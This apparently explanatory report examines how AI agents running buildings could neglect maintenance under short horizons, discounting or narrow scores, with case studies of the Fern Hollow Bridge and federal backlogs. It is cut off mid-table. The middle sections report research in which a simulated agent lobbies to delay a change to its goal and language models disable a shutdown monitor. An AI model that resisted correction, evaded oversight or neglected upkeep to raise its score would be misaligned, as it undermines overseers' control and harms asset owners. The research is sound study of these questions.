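# Deferred maintenance by AI agents that manage physical assets

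## What deferred maintenance is and how an AI manager could cause it

Deferred maintenance is upkeep or repair that someone has put off past when it was due. It is common in public buildings, bridges, vehicle fleets and power networks because putting off work saves money immediately, while the damage usually appears years later, often when someone else is in charge. Companies now sell AI systems that help run such assets, and a few can change equipment settings or issue repair orders with little human direction. These systems might maintain assets better than people have, but they might also let assets decay where nobody measures or rewards upkeep, as people often do.

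### Maintenance, repair, condition and backlog

The standard American definitions come from committees of the National Research Council. *Stewardship of Federal Facilities* (1998) defines maintenance as the work a building or machine needs to reach the useful life its owners originally expected. Repair restores something damaged or worn out to normal working order. Clearing leaves from a roof drain is maintenance, and patching the roof after water has come through is repair. Federal accounting rules count repair as part of maintenance, while people who manage buildings keep the two separate, according to the Council's *Deferred Maintenance Reporting for Federal Facilities* (2001). The term "deferred maintenance" normally covers both.

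Condition is the physical state of an asset, which determines its remaining life and its chance of failure. It differs from usefulness, since a laboratory from the 1970s can be in excellent condition and still be obsolete (National Research Council, *Predicting Outcomes of Investments in Maintenance and Repair of Federal Facilities*, 2012).

The backlog is the cost of the deferred work, and it depends heavily on the standard used. The 2012 committee counted the cost of bringing a building back to the performance its designers intended, including updates to meet current safety codes. The 1998 committee described a lower standard, the cost of reaching a minimum acceptable condition. Under FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 42* (2012), the US government's accounting rule on the subject, each agency's management decides what condition is acceptable. Management must explain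 any change of standard but need not report the condition itself. A manager can therefore reduce the reported backlog by lowering the standard, without doing any maintenance.

### Why decay stays out of sight

Buildings usually fail gradually. The 1998 committee noted that they last 30 years or more, while many of their components wear out in less than ten, and that finding early damage in roofs, pipes and foundations takes regular inspection by trained people. Without those inspections, putting off maintenance for another year always looks harmless. "Unless a roof actually falls in," the committee wrote, senior managers are unlikely to be held accountable for a building's condition in any particular year, but they are held accountable for current operations, so the money goes to operations.

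The Nassif Building in Washington, then the headquarters of the US Department of Transportation, shows how long this can go on. In October 1995, several employees complained of symptoms that suggested "sick building syndrome". Investigators found that more than half of the roof drains were leaking into the tenth-floor ceiling and that two of the four main ventilating units had worn out completely, probably some time before. The complaints revealed the decay only after the drains had failed. Staff had to move out floor by floor during the cleaning and repairs, and the National Academies committee put the government's cost at more than $13 million, not counting health effects and lost work.

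Some equipment gives even less warning. NASA's *Facilities Maintenance and Operations Management* (2015), which sets rules for the agency's own sites, has a category of "hidden" functions, whose failure produces no immediate sign. For example, a circuit breaker that operates only during a short circuit can stay broken, unnoticed, until one occurs.

Deferring maintenance also raises its eventual cost. For example, the National Research Council notes that fixing a minor leak early can save an owner from replacing the whole roof. Later repairs also may not restore the service life that an asset loses to poor upkeep.

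### When leaving a part alone is sensible

Skipping maintenance can be a deliberate policy rather than neglect. Under a policy called run to failure, a manager replaces a part only when it breaks, which is the cheapest choice for many parts. NASA accepts this as a "conscious decision" where a failure would cost little or where preventing it would cost substantially more than the failure itself. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for building professionals, likewise advises no maintenance where a failure would not affect safety, security, the environment, the owner's mission or lifetime cost. The usual candidates are small, redundant and unimportant items.

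Overhauling a complex machine on a fixed schedule often raises its failure rate, because newly fitted parts introduce early failures into a system that had been running steadily. The WBDG cites three studies in which age explained only 8 to 23 percent of failures and the rest were random. So an agent that cancels half of a building's scheduled overhauls may be doing its job well.

Such a policy differs from neglect because somebody has compared the full cost of failure, including losses to other people, with the cost of prevention and found that prevention costs more. Neglect means skipping work that an honest comparison would have favoured. The policy is easily justified for a light bulb in a corridor, but not for a roof, because water damages whatever lies beneath it and a new roof costs far more than cleaning a drain.

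### Agents, rewards and a building to run

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over time towards a goal, with little human direction. A simple thermostat follows one fixed rule, but an agent managing a building might read the weather forecast, cool the lobby before a hot afternoon and send a technician to look at a noisy fan.

An AI manager's reward is the score that developers train or instruct it to maximise. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries an action, often in a simulation, and a program calculates the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. After many repetitions, the agent has learned behaviour that scores well. Anything the reward leaves out shapes that behaviour only if it eventually affects something the reward counts.

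Many newer agents are built around a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, and developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and finish tasks. It becomes an agent when they connect it to tools such as sensor feeds, equipment controls and a work-order system. Its goal comes largely from written instructions. It will also have learned from its training text that roofs need maintenance, which a controller trained from scratch in a simulator would not have learned. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its instructions, its earlier training and the information its tools provide.

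Suppose the owner of a ten-storey office block hands its daily running to an agent and scores the agent on the energy bill and the number of tenant complaints. The agent can assign the hours of a small maintenance crew. Its score doesn't include the condition of the roof. Any real contract would be more complicated, but these aims are realistic. In July, the Utah company PassiveLogic announced a system for autonomous control of buildings, which it says is meant to maximise comfort and minimise energy use (PassiveLogic, 2026).

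An agent whose score omits the roof has a reason to neglect it when roof work lowers the score in other ways. Crew hours spent on the roof can't go to the ventilation system, where they would cut the energy bill, and a day of hammering above the tenth floor brings complaints. If roof work had no such effects, the agent would have no reason to prefer doing it or skipping it.

### Neglect by incentive and neglect by error

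Suppose that spending the crew's yearly roof-care hours on the ventilation instead would save $3,000 of energy, but that a neglected roof begins to leak in its sixth year. The wet insulation and annoyed tenants would then lower the agent's score by the equivalent of $40,000.

Whether the agent maintains the roof depends on the horizon, the period over which the owner counts the agent's results. With a one-year horizon, the agent gains $3,000 by skipping the roof's upkeep in the first year and loses nothing. The same is true in each of the next few years, so the roof goes untended until it leaks. This is neglect by incentive, which means skipping upkeep because doing so raises the agent's reward.

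With a horizon of ten years, the agent gains $30,000 by skipping upkeep but loses $40,000, so doing the upkeep now earns it more reward. If it skips the work anyway, because it failed to foresee the leak or had no information about the drains, that is neglect by error. In neglect by error, an agent skips upkeep because of poor planning or missing knowledge, even though skipping lowers its own reward.

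Scoring the agent over a longer period does not always remove the incentive to skip maintenance. The owner might pay $500,000 for the new roof, but the agent's score does not include that expense. If the top floor is vacant, few tenants will complain about the leak, and it might lower the agent's score by only $10,000. The agent would then score higher by skipping the maintenance, even over ten years.

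Neglect by error and neglect by incentive look the same on the roof, where the drain is blocked either way, but progress in AI should affect them very differently. Neglect by error should shrink as models get better at forecasting and know more about buildings, provided they get the information they need. Neglect by incentive has no such tendency and could get worse, because a more capable agent can work out more exactly which jobs it can drop before the consequences reach its score. Better sensors and planning help against error, whereas neglect by incentive calls for a change in what the owner measures, or for how long. An owner who sees an agent neglect the roof and waits for the next model may therefore find that the neglect continues.

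Greater capability could also reduce deferred maintenance. A better language model may understand better what the owner wants and clear the drains even though no one scores it for doing so, as a conscientious human caretaker does. How far training on narrow scores weakens that disposition is an empirical question that we can't answer by reasoning about incentives alone.

### The case for expecting better upkeep

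Many people in the buildings trade expect AI to reduce neglect, with good reason. Software does not get tired, can watch every sensor at once, and does not have to win elections. Noda, a Washington company that sells such software, describes it in *Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations Is Here* as a "tireless" engineer that monitors every asset for faults and degradation. Noda also says human engineers spend about 70 percent of their time on administration, coordination and sorting through problems. They also have too many problems to sort. Noda's *Agentic AI for building operations* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found an average of 245 faults per building each month across 317 buildings.

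If the claims about the software hold up, these advantages could reduce neglect by error, but only where the agent has data. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that 60 percent of commercial buildings above 50,000 square feet have a building automation system, the network of sensors and controls an agent would normally work through. Among smaller buildings, the share is 13 percent. These systems mainly monitor heating, cooling and ventilation equipment, and they usually receive no signal from parts such as the roof membrane.

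An AI agent can have the same incentive to neglect buildings as public officials, even though it has no elections or career. According to the 1998 committee, officials neglected buildings because they answered for the current year's operations and hardly ever for the buildings' condition. An agent can be judged the same way. Noda, for example, expresses its customers' gains as growth in net operating income, which is a building's revenue minus its running costs. By convention, that figure excludes capital spending such as a new roof. Routine roof care therefore lowers it this year, while the expense of replacing a neglected roof early is never counted. This doesn't imply that Noda's software neglects roofs, but an owner who judged any agent by operating income alone would be rewarding it for neglecting them.

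### What agents may do in buildings today

Three products announced in 2026 show how much authority agents now have over buildings. Most of what follows comes from the vendors' descriptions of their products.

Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition on October 14. Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode (Climate Control News, *AI platform for facility operations*, 2026). But the company had not switched on the autonomous mode, according to *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Suresh Venkatarayalu, Honeywell's chief technology officer, expected people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years. For now, operators decide whether to follow the agents' advice. In the main trial, at a headquarters building of the chipmaker Nvidia, the first two of five performance targets were false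 alarms and energy, similar to the score in the office-block example. But Honeywell also offers agents that look for emerging faults in heating and cooling equipment.

*Willow live in 47 countries* (Climate Control News, September 30, 2026) describes new agents from Willow that have more freedom to act. Its "control agents" test equipment and adjust it to suit schedules or occupancy. Each customer sets the limits, which range from recommending a change to making it without approval, and people can override or reverse what an agent does. Other Willow agents filter out low-value alarms and issue work orders. The company reports that Dallas-Fort Worth airport saved nearly $4 million in a year, partly through "deferred capital replacement". That could mean that better care made equipment last longer, which is good stewardship, or that the airport put off replacements it needed, and the first-year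 saving would look the same in both cases.

Noda's advertising suggests more autonomy than its product description does. On June 2, Noda (2026) announced a platform that finds and fixes problems "without requiring human intervention", and Commercial Observer's *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* put the company's portfolio at 1,200 buildings. But in its answers to customers' questions, Noda names only one case in which the software acts on equipment by itself. It can reduce or shift a building's electricity demand, for instance when the utility sends a signal, using equipment that engineers have set up and tested for the purpose. A person must accept every other project before anything changes. These answers are more specific than the announcement and are probably a better guide to what the software does.

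The IEEE Computer Society judges that most industrial deployments are still at the earliest stage, where agents monitor equipment and flag anomalies for people to review. Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* describes a similar division of labour in the chipmaker's own facilities, where AI handles routine pattern recognition and forecasting while people make the decisions that require judgment or affect safety.

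Human approval protects a building less well from what an agent fails to do than from what it does. Even if the office-block agent needed a signature for every action, it could let the roof decay by never proposing roof work. Noda's software ranks projects by financial impact, and both Willow's and Honeywell's agents sort alarms. Sorting is useful because many alarms are false, an estimated 90 to 95 percent of those in the Nvidia building's security and access system, according to Venkatarayalu. Lichtenberg reported that Honeywell's operators can also open each alarm the agents have classified and mark whether they agree, so they can catch a real fault that an agent has dismissed. But they can't catch a blocked roof drain this way, because it never set off an alarm.

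## When skipping upkeep is the best policy: a pump and a simulated car factory

An agent that knows exactly when a machine will break may still skip its maintenance because doing so earns more reward. With a single pump, this can happen because the agent gives later costs less weight, the owner stops counting costs too early, or the damage is charged to another budget. In a simulated car factory, a less obvious cause is a safety feature that makes the agent plan as if its goal will never change.

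### One pump over two years

Suppose an agent looks after a small pump. If the agent pays $5 a month for upkeep in months 0 to 23, the pump keeps running. Without upkeep, the pump fails at month 24 and a new one costs $600. The agent's reward is minus the money it spends, and it knows all these figures. The example ignores everything after month 24, including the fact that a new pump is worth more than an old one.

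If the agent simply adds up costs, it should spend $120 on upkeep to avoid a $600 bill. But reinforcement learning usually multiplies each future result by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every time step until that result occurs. With a monthly discount factor of g, a dollar next month counts as g dollars, a dollar in two months as g², and a dollar in two years as g²⁴.

Skipping upkeep saves 5 + 5g + 5g² + … + 5g²³, which equals 5(1 − g²⁴)/(1 − g), and costs 600g²⁴. The agent earns more by skipping whenever the saving is larger than the cost.

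| Monthly discount factor | Saved by skipping upkeep | Cost of the new pump, discounted | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | $120 | $600 | Maintain |
| 0.99 | $107 | $471 | Maintain |
| 0.90 | $46.0 | $47.9 | Maintain, but only just |
| 0.85 | $32.7 | $12.1 | Skip |

The savings from skipping upkeep equal the replacement cost at a discount factor of about 0.898. Discounting shrinks the replacement cost more than the savings because the whole $600 comes at the end, while the savings start at once. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.85 cuts the discounted savings by about 70 percent and the discounted replacement cost by 97 percent.

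An owner's ordinary preference for having money sooner would not justify skipping upkeep. Someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year has a monthly factor of about 0.996, and would be comparing $115 of upkeep with a $544 pump. At the break-even factor, a dollar a year from now is worth only 27 cents, which implies an annual interest rate of more than 260 percent. So the agent with a factor of 0.85 is neglecting the pump from the owner's point of view, even though it has calculated its own reward correctly, which makes this a case of neglect by incentive.

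### An early end date and another budget

A short horizon has the same effect without any discounting, as it did with the office-block roof. If the owner counts only 12 months of the pump's results, skipping upkeep saves $60 and costs nothing.

A longer horizon may only postpone the neglect. Suppose the pump always lasts 24 months after upkeep stops, and the owner counts results for ten years. The agent's best plan is to maintain the pump for eight years and then stop, since the pump will last until the counting ends, even though whoever takes over in year eleven will get a pump that is about to fail.

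The agent also has reason to skip upkeep if the pump's replacement, like the new roof, is paid for from a budget that doesn't count toward the agent's score. Skipping then saves money at no cost to the agent, so it is the best policy at every discount factor and over every horizon. Charging a small share of the replacement to the agent's budget may not be enough to change this. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the share would have to be at least 23 percent for upkeep to be worthwhile.

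### Charging for the life used up

The owner can keep the 12-month horizon and add a handover charge, deducted at the end for any asset life used up and not restored. At month 12, an unmaintained pump has used up half of its 24-month life, so the owner deducts half the price of a new one, or $300. Skipping upkeep then saves $60 but costs $300, so the agent does the upkeep. The charge doesn't have to be very accurate, because without discounting, any amount above $60 would have the same effect.

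The charge also works when another budget buys the new pump, because the owner deducts it from the agent's score. It also offsets some discounting, because it comes a year before the failure would. At a monthly discount factor of 0.85, skipping upkeep saves $28.6 over the 12 months, while the $300 charge counts as $42.7, so the agent maintains a pump that it would otherwise have neglected. Below a factor of about 0.81, the agent skips upkeep again.

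All of this assumes that someone can tell at month 12 how much life the pump has left. If a neglected pump and a well-kept one look the same to the inspector, the owner can't charge for the difference.

### Why the length of a step matters

Discount factors in research papers apply per step, and a step can be five minutes or a year, so the numbers are easy to misread.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to inspect and repair a simulated system of four deteriorating components, with a discount factor of 0.8. Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, used 0.995 for the reinforcement-learning agents in their theme-park simulator. Those agents take one action a day, so their discount factor compounds to about 0.86 over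 30 days. An agent that discounted the pump's costs at that monthly rate would skip the upkeep, because it would save about $35 and the replacement would count as only $16 after discounting. If each step in the repair study stood for a year, 0.8 would correspond to about 0.98 a month, and the agent would maintain the pump.

Controllers for heating and cooling often use much shorter time steps. The controller in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) sets a hotel's cooling valves every five minutes, with a discount factor of 0.98. The heat-pump controller in *Counter-Dyna* (2026) acts every hour, with a factor of 0.95. The table shows what a dollar of later cost would be worth today under each system's discount factor.

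| System | Length of a step | Discount factor | $1 one day ahead | $1 thirty days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel cooling valves | 5 minutes | 0.98 | 0.3 cents | Practically nothing |
| Heat pump | 1 hour | 0.95 | 29 cents | Practically nothing |
| Simulated theme park | 1 day | 0.995 | 99.5 cents | 86 cents |

A common rule of thumb is to divide 1 by the difference between 1 and the discount factor, which gives the number of steps after which a penalty counts for a little over a third of its full value. For the hotel valves that is 50 steps, or about four hours. So far the hotel system has only logged its advice and has not moved any valves, and four hours is reasonable for a controller whose reward covers comfort, energy and valve use. But if a developer gave such a controller a maintenance crew to manage without changing the discount factor, a breakdown next month would have no effect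 on what it learned.

Training programs also divide an agent's experience into episodes, whose length can be mistaken for a horizon. Bhustali and colleagues cut their training episodes at 50 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.8, a cost 50 steps away counts for about a hundred-thousandth of its value. At the cut, the program adds an estimate of the costs still to come, based on the state of the components. Without that estimate, the agent would learn that worn parts cost nothing in the last few steps. Ali and colleagues likewise treat a time limit as an interruption. A good estimate has the same effect as the handover charge, because it includes the expected cost of any component left in poor condition.

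DeepMind and Google did not use a discount factor when they tested a cooling controller in two commercial buildings, experiments they describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they chose a fixed horizon instead because facility managers found it easier to reason about. A fixed horizon gives full weight to everything before its end date and ignores the rest, so a manager can easily see whether a roof or a pump falls outside it.

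A language-model agent that works from written instructions may have no explicit discount factor. In the theme-park simulator, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues told the language models to maximise the value of the park. They scored each game after 50 or 100 days by adding the resale value of rides and shops to the final cash. Resale value could act as a handover charge only if it fell when a ride was in poor condition.

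### A factory whose goal changes

The pump's agent has the same goal throughout, but an owner may change what an asset is for, and the new use may depend on equipment that the old one didn't need. Holtman (2020) simulated such a change in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at solving problems in general. The paper is mainly about designing an agent that lets people change its goal, and neglected maintenance is a side effect of the design.

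The agent runs a factory that can make ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each time step. At first, a petrol car earns it 2 points and an electric car 1 point. After the sixth step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and give the agent a new goal, under which a petrol car loses it 2 points and an electric car still earns 1. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby, which delays the change. The safety design is supposed to prevent this lobbying.

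The machines that make electric cars break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to service them. Stopping means losing ten petrol cars, worth 20 points. Each later step of electric production earns 10 points, so without discounting, two steps make up the loss.

Holtman compared three agents, each following the best plan for its own reward. In the traces below, p stands for ten petrol cars, e for ten electric cars, M for the service, > for nine petrol cars plus lobbying, and o for doing nothing. # marks the change of goal, and * the breakdown.

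| Agent | First twelve steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | `ppMpp>p#eeeee` |
| Agent with the safety design | `pppppp#eee*ooo` |
| Agent with the safety design and an upkeep penalty | `ppMppp#eeeeee` |

The ordinary agent foresees that it will soon be making electric cars, so it services the machines. It also lobbies once, giving up one petrol car to delay the change by a step. The agent with the safety design doesn't lobby, but it doesn't service the machines either. It makes electric cars for three steps after the change, until the machines break, and then stands idle. It could still make petrol cars, but it would now lose 20 points a step, so doing nothing is its best remaining choice.

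### How the safety design removes the reason for upkeep

When people change the agent's goal, the design gives it a one-off reward adjustment equal to what it could have earned from then on under the old goal, minus what it can earn under the new one. Suppose that over the remaining ten steps, without discounting, petrol cars would have earned 200 points under the old goal and electric cars will earn 100 under the new one. The agent receives an adjustment of 100 points, so its total is 200 whether or not the goal changes, and it has nothing to gain from lobbying.

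Unfortunately, the same compensation replaces the points the agent loses through neglect. If the electric-car machines are going to break after three more steps, the agent can earn only 30 points under the new goal, so it receives 170 in compensation and its total is still 200. Servicing the machines would have taken away 20 points and added none, so the best plan is to let them break.

Reducing the output lost to servicing would not solve the problem. In an earlier version of the test in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), protecting the machines would have reduced output by a single car, and the agent still didn't do it. With full compensation, the agent has no reason to accept even a small loss. Holtman responded by adding to an existing list of requirements for agents that accept correction. The new requirement is that they should have an incentive to maintain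 the sensors and equipment they will need after the change.

This is an unusually pure case of neglect by incentive. The agent has a perfect model of the factory and knows that the change and the breakdown are coming, but its reward makes it act as if its goal will last forever. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government office that keeps granting subsidies under a failed policy until the policy ends. The blindness can also cause waste. In another simulation, the agent stops production at step 6 to build extra petrol-car equipment, and the goal changes before it ever uses the equipment.

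A building manager could run into the same problem. Suppose the top floor of an office block is vacant, and the owner plans to rent it out next year and start counting its tenants' complaints then. An agent with this safety design would have no reason to maintain the floor's ventilation in the meantime, even if it had read the owner's plan.

A newer design might have the same gap. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) scores each action by what it would achieve for the original goal if the agent refused all changes, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. In one experiment, language models could disable a monitor that might otherwise shut them down. They did so 73 percent of the time under an ordinary goal and 1 percent under Hudson's version. But an agent that chooses its actions as if it will keep its present goal has no reason to maintain equipment needed only for its next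 goal, unless the designer includes that maintenance in the present goal.

### A penalty that restores servicing

Holtman takes that approach with the factory by adding a penalty to the original petrol-car goal. At every step, the reward function computes how many points an agent with the electric-car goal could still earn from the factory in its present state. If the total is below 5, the petrol-car agent loses 10,000 points.

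The agent still plans as if it will make petrol cars forever. In that plan, the electric-car machines break at step 10, which triggers the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up 20 points at step 3, so it services the machines, as the last trace shows. It still doesn't lobby, because the penalty doesn't depend on when people change the goal.

However, the five-point threshold is only half of what the factory earns from one step of electric production, so machines that could run for just one more step before breaking would meet it. The penalty prevents the complete loss of electric production but does little to keep the machines in good condition. A higher threshold would preserve more of their remaining life.

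The designer also has to know which abilities to protect. Holtman notes that this penalty would not keep the factory flexible enough to switch to making paperclips, and suggests adding up penalties over a list of possible future goals. This resembles penalizing side effects, which are changes an agent makes in the world that its reward does not count, but the aim here is to preserve the agent's own equipment.

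A very large penalty can cause problems when breakdowns are uncertain. Holtman warned that another 10,000-point penalty, meant to stop an agent's goal from being corrupted, might lead the agent to use a lot of resources on protection against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. The upkeep penalty could have a similar effect. A one percent chance of losing the electric-car machines would count as a loss of at least 100 points, equal to five full steps of petrol production, so the agent might service them far more often than an owner would want.

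The factory is a toy model, and its agents don't learn. A simulator calculates the best plan for an agent that knows exactly how the factory works, when the machines will break and when people will change the goal. The traces therefore show which behaviour each reward favours, but not how often a trained agent would behave that way. A real agent would have to predict the breakdown from incomplete data, and might service the machines unnecessarily or miss the problem.

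Holtman also describes a learning version of the agent, which plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The penalty could fail for this version for the same reason that a 12-month horizon is too short for the pump. If the agent looked four steps ahead from step 3, it would predict working machines and no penalty through step 7, so it would miss its only chance to service them.

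## Known defects left unrepaired: the Fern Hollow Bridge and US federal buildings

The agent in Holtman's factory knew when its machines would break and let them break. People also leave known defects in bridges and public buildings unrepaired, though they rarely know when the structure will fail. Inspectors had reported holes in the steel legs of Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge for more than 16 years before it fell. US federal agencies publish estimates of what their postponed repairs would cost, and the total has more than doubled since 2017.

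### How the bridge fell

At about 6:37 a.m. on January 28, 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed and fell about 100 feet into a Pittsburgh park. A bus and four other vehicles were on it, and another car drove off the broken end after the collapse began. Two people suffered serious injuries. Traffic was lighter than usual because of snow and delayed school openings.

In *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the collapse to clogged drains. The builders used weathering steel, which needs no paint because its surface rusts into a dense layer that protects the metal underneath. That layer forms only if the steel dries out between wettings. At Fern Hollow, water from the clogged drains ran down the legs and wet debris piled up at the bottom, so the steel kept corroding.

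The failure began in a steel plate near the foot of the southwest leg, where the leg changes angle. The plate held the leg's outer faces together and was originally three-quarters of an inch thick, but only about an eighth of that thickness remained over much of its area. When the plate failed, the leg gave way, and the bridge had no other support that could carry the load. In a computer model, the same bridge without corrosion carried that morning's traffic easily.

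Ordinary upkeep would probably have prevented this. Investigators visited a similar 1972 bridge in West Virginia by the same designer. Its drains looked recently cleaned, and a rust-inhibiting coating applied in 2020 covered the vulnerable steel. The investigators saw no corrosion on the bridge's legs.

### What the inspectors recorded

The 2005 inspection report described a 2-by-4-inch hole in the southwest leg. By 2013 the largest hole measured 11 by 11 inches, and by 2021 it was 12 by 12. From 2007 on, almost every report recommended repairing the legs, and all but one of the routine reports recommended clearing the drains. The city cleared them once, in 2009, and by 2011 some had clogged again. A 2009 repair project was supposed to include coating the lower legs against rust. The public works department postponed the coating because of the weather, and investigators found no sign that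 anyone ever did it.

The city knew about the defects, but the inspectors had measured them badly. They did not clean off the rust or record how much steel remained around the holes. They rated the structure above the supports 4, or "poor", on a scale from 0 to 9, although according to the Federal Highway Administration their own notes justified a 3 ("serious") or even a 2 ("critical"). One engineer who had led inspections told investigators that inspectors were not supposed to base the overall rating on a single problem. That is reasonable for many structures, but this bridge would collapse if any one of its four legs failed.

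Engineers who calculated the bridge's capacity in 2014 made three further mistakes. They assumed 3 inches of asphalt when the road surface was nearly twice as thick, and they overestimated how well the legs would resist buckling. They also treated a large hole at the bottom of a leg as a slight thinning of the whole leg. They calculated a weight limit of 26 tons. The NTSB found that correcting all three mistakes would have brought the limit below 3 tons, which would have required the city to close the bridge.

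### Which repairs the city made

Pennsylvania's inspectors give each recommended repair a priority code with a deadline. At Fern Hollow, the code largely determined whether the work happened.

| Priority code | Deadline | Examples at Fern Hollow, 2005–2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (critical) | 7 days | Fix weight-limit signs, remove a corroded light pole, remove a rusted cross-brace | Done |
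| 2 (priority) | 24 months | Repair the holes and stiffeners in the legs | Never done |
| 5 (routine) | Next work cycle | Clear debris from the steel | Not done |

Of the jobs coded 2, the city completed only the repair of leaking downspouts and the re-tightening of the cables that braced the legs. Inspectors first gave the leg repairs a code of 2 in 2007, so the 24-month deadline had passed seven times by 2021. Each new report repeated the recommendation, which in effect reset the deadline.

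The state transportation department, PennDOT, recorded all the codes but produced tracking reports only for codes 0 and 1. Its assistant chief bridge engineer told investigators that an item coded 2 would "fall off" any report. PennDOT also had no power to order the repairs, but it could close a bridge or lower its weight limit.

The NTSB concluded that better measurements of the remaining steel would probably not have changed the city's response, because the city was already ignoring inspectors' repair recommendations. Labeling the bridge's legs "fracture-critical" might have changed it. Engineers use that term for a steel part that is under tension and whose failure would probably bring down some or all of the bridge. The legs met that definition, but the engineer who drew up the inspection plan thought they were only under compression and left them off the list. State guidance gave holes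 in fracture-critical girders as an example of code 0. The NTSB judged that with the right label, the leg repairs would probably have received that code too and prompted action within a week.

That judgment is based on small jobs. Fixing signs and removing a light pole are much cheaper than rebuilding the legs of a bridge, so the city might have been slower with a large repair even at code 0. But an urgent code would have brought more attention from the state, and closing the bridge would have been enough to protect the people who used it.

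The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collapse was that the plate corroded and failed because the city did not act on repeated recommendations. It also found that the poor inspections, the incomplete list of fracture-critical parts, the wrong load calculations and PennDOT's weak oversight contributed.

The city did not dispute the findings. But its poor records and personnel problems made it hard to determine why maintenance had gone undone for decades, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *NTSB cites Pittsburgh, state, federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024). Leaving the legs off the list was clearly an error. The city's neglect of most repairs coded 2 to 5 looks more like a response to incentives, since PennDOT produced tracking reports only for the more urgent codes, but the surviving records are not enough to confirm this.

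### A growing federal backlog, partly from new ways of counting

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Real Property* (2025) that the estimated maintenance backlog of civilian and military agencies rose from $171 billion in fiscal year 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. A Treasury Department table (2026) puts the backlog at about $391 billion in September 2025, including some $37 billion for public land and heritage assets such as monuments. The Department of Defense has most of the backlog. Its share grew from $137 billion in 2020 to an estimated $285 billion in 2025, according to GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026).

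Some of the increase comes from changes in how agencies estimate their backlogs. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2023) examined four civilian agencies whose combined backlog had grown by 83 percent in five years. At three of them, estimating methods or changes to those methods had contributed to increases of up to 40 percent in a single year, and the agencies had not explained this. In a separate audit of public lands, GAO found that the backlogs of the National Park Service and the Bureau of Land Management had risen partly because the agencies began adding a markup for the cost of carrying out projects.

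Estimates of the maintenance backlog at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices for other federal agencies, have varied widely. The GSA reported a backlog of $3.1 billion for 2022, according to FEDweek's *Deferred maintenance taking a toll on federal buildings, says GSA*. By June 2026 its figure was $25.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Federal Building Selloff Faces $26 Billion Repair Hole* (2026). Three months earlier, the Public Buildings Reform Board, a federal watchdog, had put the cost at $50 billion (The Washington Times, 2026).

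Decay alone can't explain an eightfold rise in under four years. GSA has said it would need more than $1.6 billion a year to stop the backlog from growing, according to FEDweek. At about that rate, the backlog would have grown by only about $6 billion even if GSA had made no repairs. Most of the other $16 billion or so must come from higher prices, newly discovered defects and different ways of counting.

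Spending figures, which don't depend on the backlog, still show a shortage of maintenance. The Defense Department uses a model to estimate how much it should spend each year to keep its buildings in working order, and it aims to fund at least 90 percent of that amount. From 2021 to 2025, the Army, Navy and Air Force generally asked for around 80 percent. The Marine Corps went from 80 percent to 40, which officials attributed to a shift of money towards larger restoration projects. Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota received an average of 40 percent of the recommended amount.

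A backlog is also a poor measure of danger, because it combines urgent repairs with unimportant ones. Since May 2024, federal reporting rules have required agencies to describe their estimating methods and state the minimum needed to keep essential facilities working. The Department of Energy now reports that about 37 percent of its backlog is for buildings and other assets critical to its mission.

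### Why officials can always wait one more year

The National Research Council observed that officials have an incentive to delay repairs because decay is slow and they are held accountable for current operations. In each yearly budget, an official weighs a definite saving against one more year of damage, which is usually small.

At Fern Hollow, for example, the largest hole grew by about an inch in each direction between the 2013 and 2021 reports, so the leg would have looked much the same from one year to the next. In the terms used for the pump, such an official has a one-year horizon that restarts with every budget, and maintenance never recovers its cost within that horizon.

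Maintenance managers have also lacked the evidence to make a persuasive case for funding. According to research cited by the Council, officials are most persuaded by the future costs that maintenance would avoid, but managers seldom have those figures. They can usually offer only the size of the backlog.

Putting off maintenance can be expensive even within the same year. In 1990, a National Academies committee reported that many US Navy bases had put off inspecting and repairing their steam traps, which are valves that drain water from steam pipes without letting the steam escape. Failed traps wasted up to 20 percent of the steam the boilers produced and cost the Navy $23 million a year. A Navy survey found that each dollar spent on the traps saved at least $3 of steam.

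A short horizon can't fully explain why the steam traps went unrepaired, because a failed trap wastes fuel from the day it fails. Perhaps the bases didn't know how much steam they were losing, or the people who paid for repairs didn't pay for the fuel. An agent that cared only about this year would still have reason to fix the traps if it had good data and was scored on the energy bill, but it could still neglect the roof.

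### Does a dollar deferred cost several dollars later?

People in facilities management often claim that each dollar of deferred maintenance costs several dollars later, but the origin of the claim is unclear and research offers little support for a single ratio. In 1994 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, found "very little study" of what deferral costs, and the National Research Council was still quoting that finding in 2001. The 1990 committee did report figures for three kinds of asset.

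| Asset | Maintenance | Cost or benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
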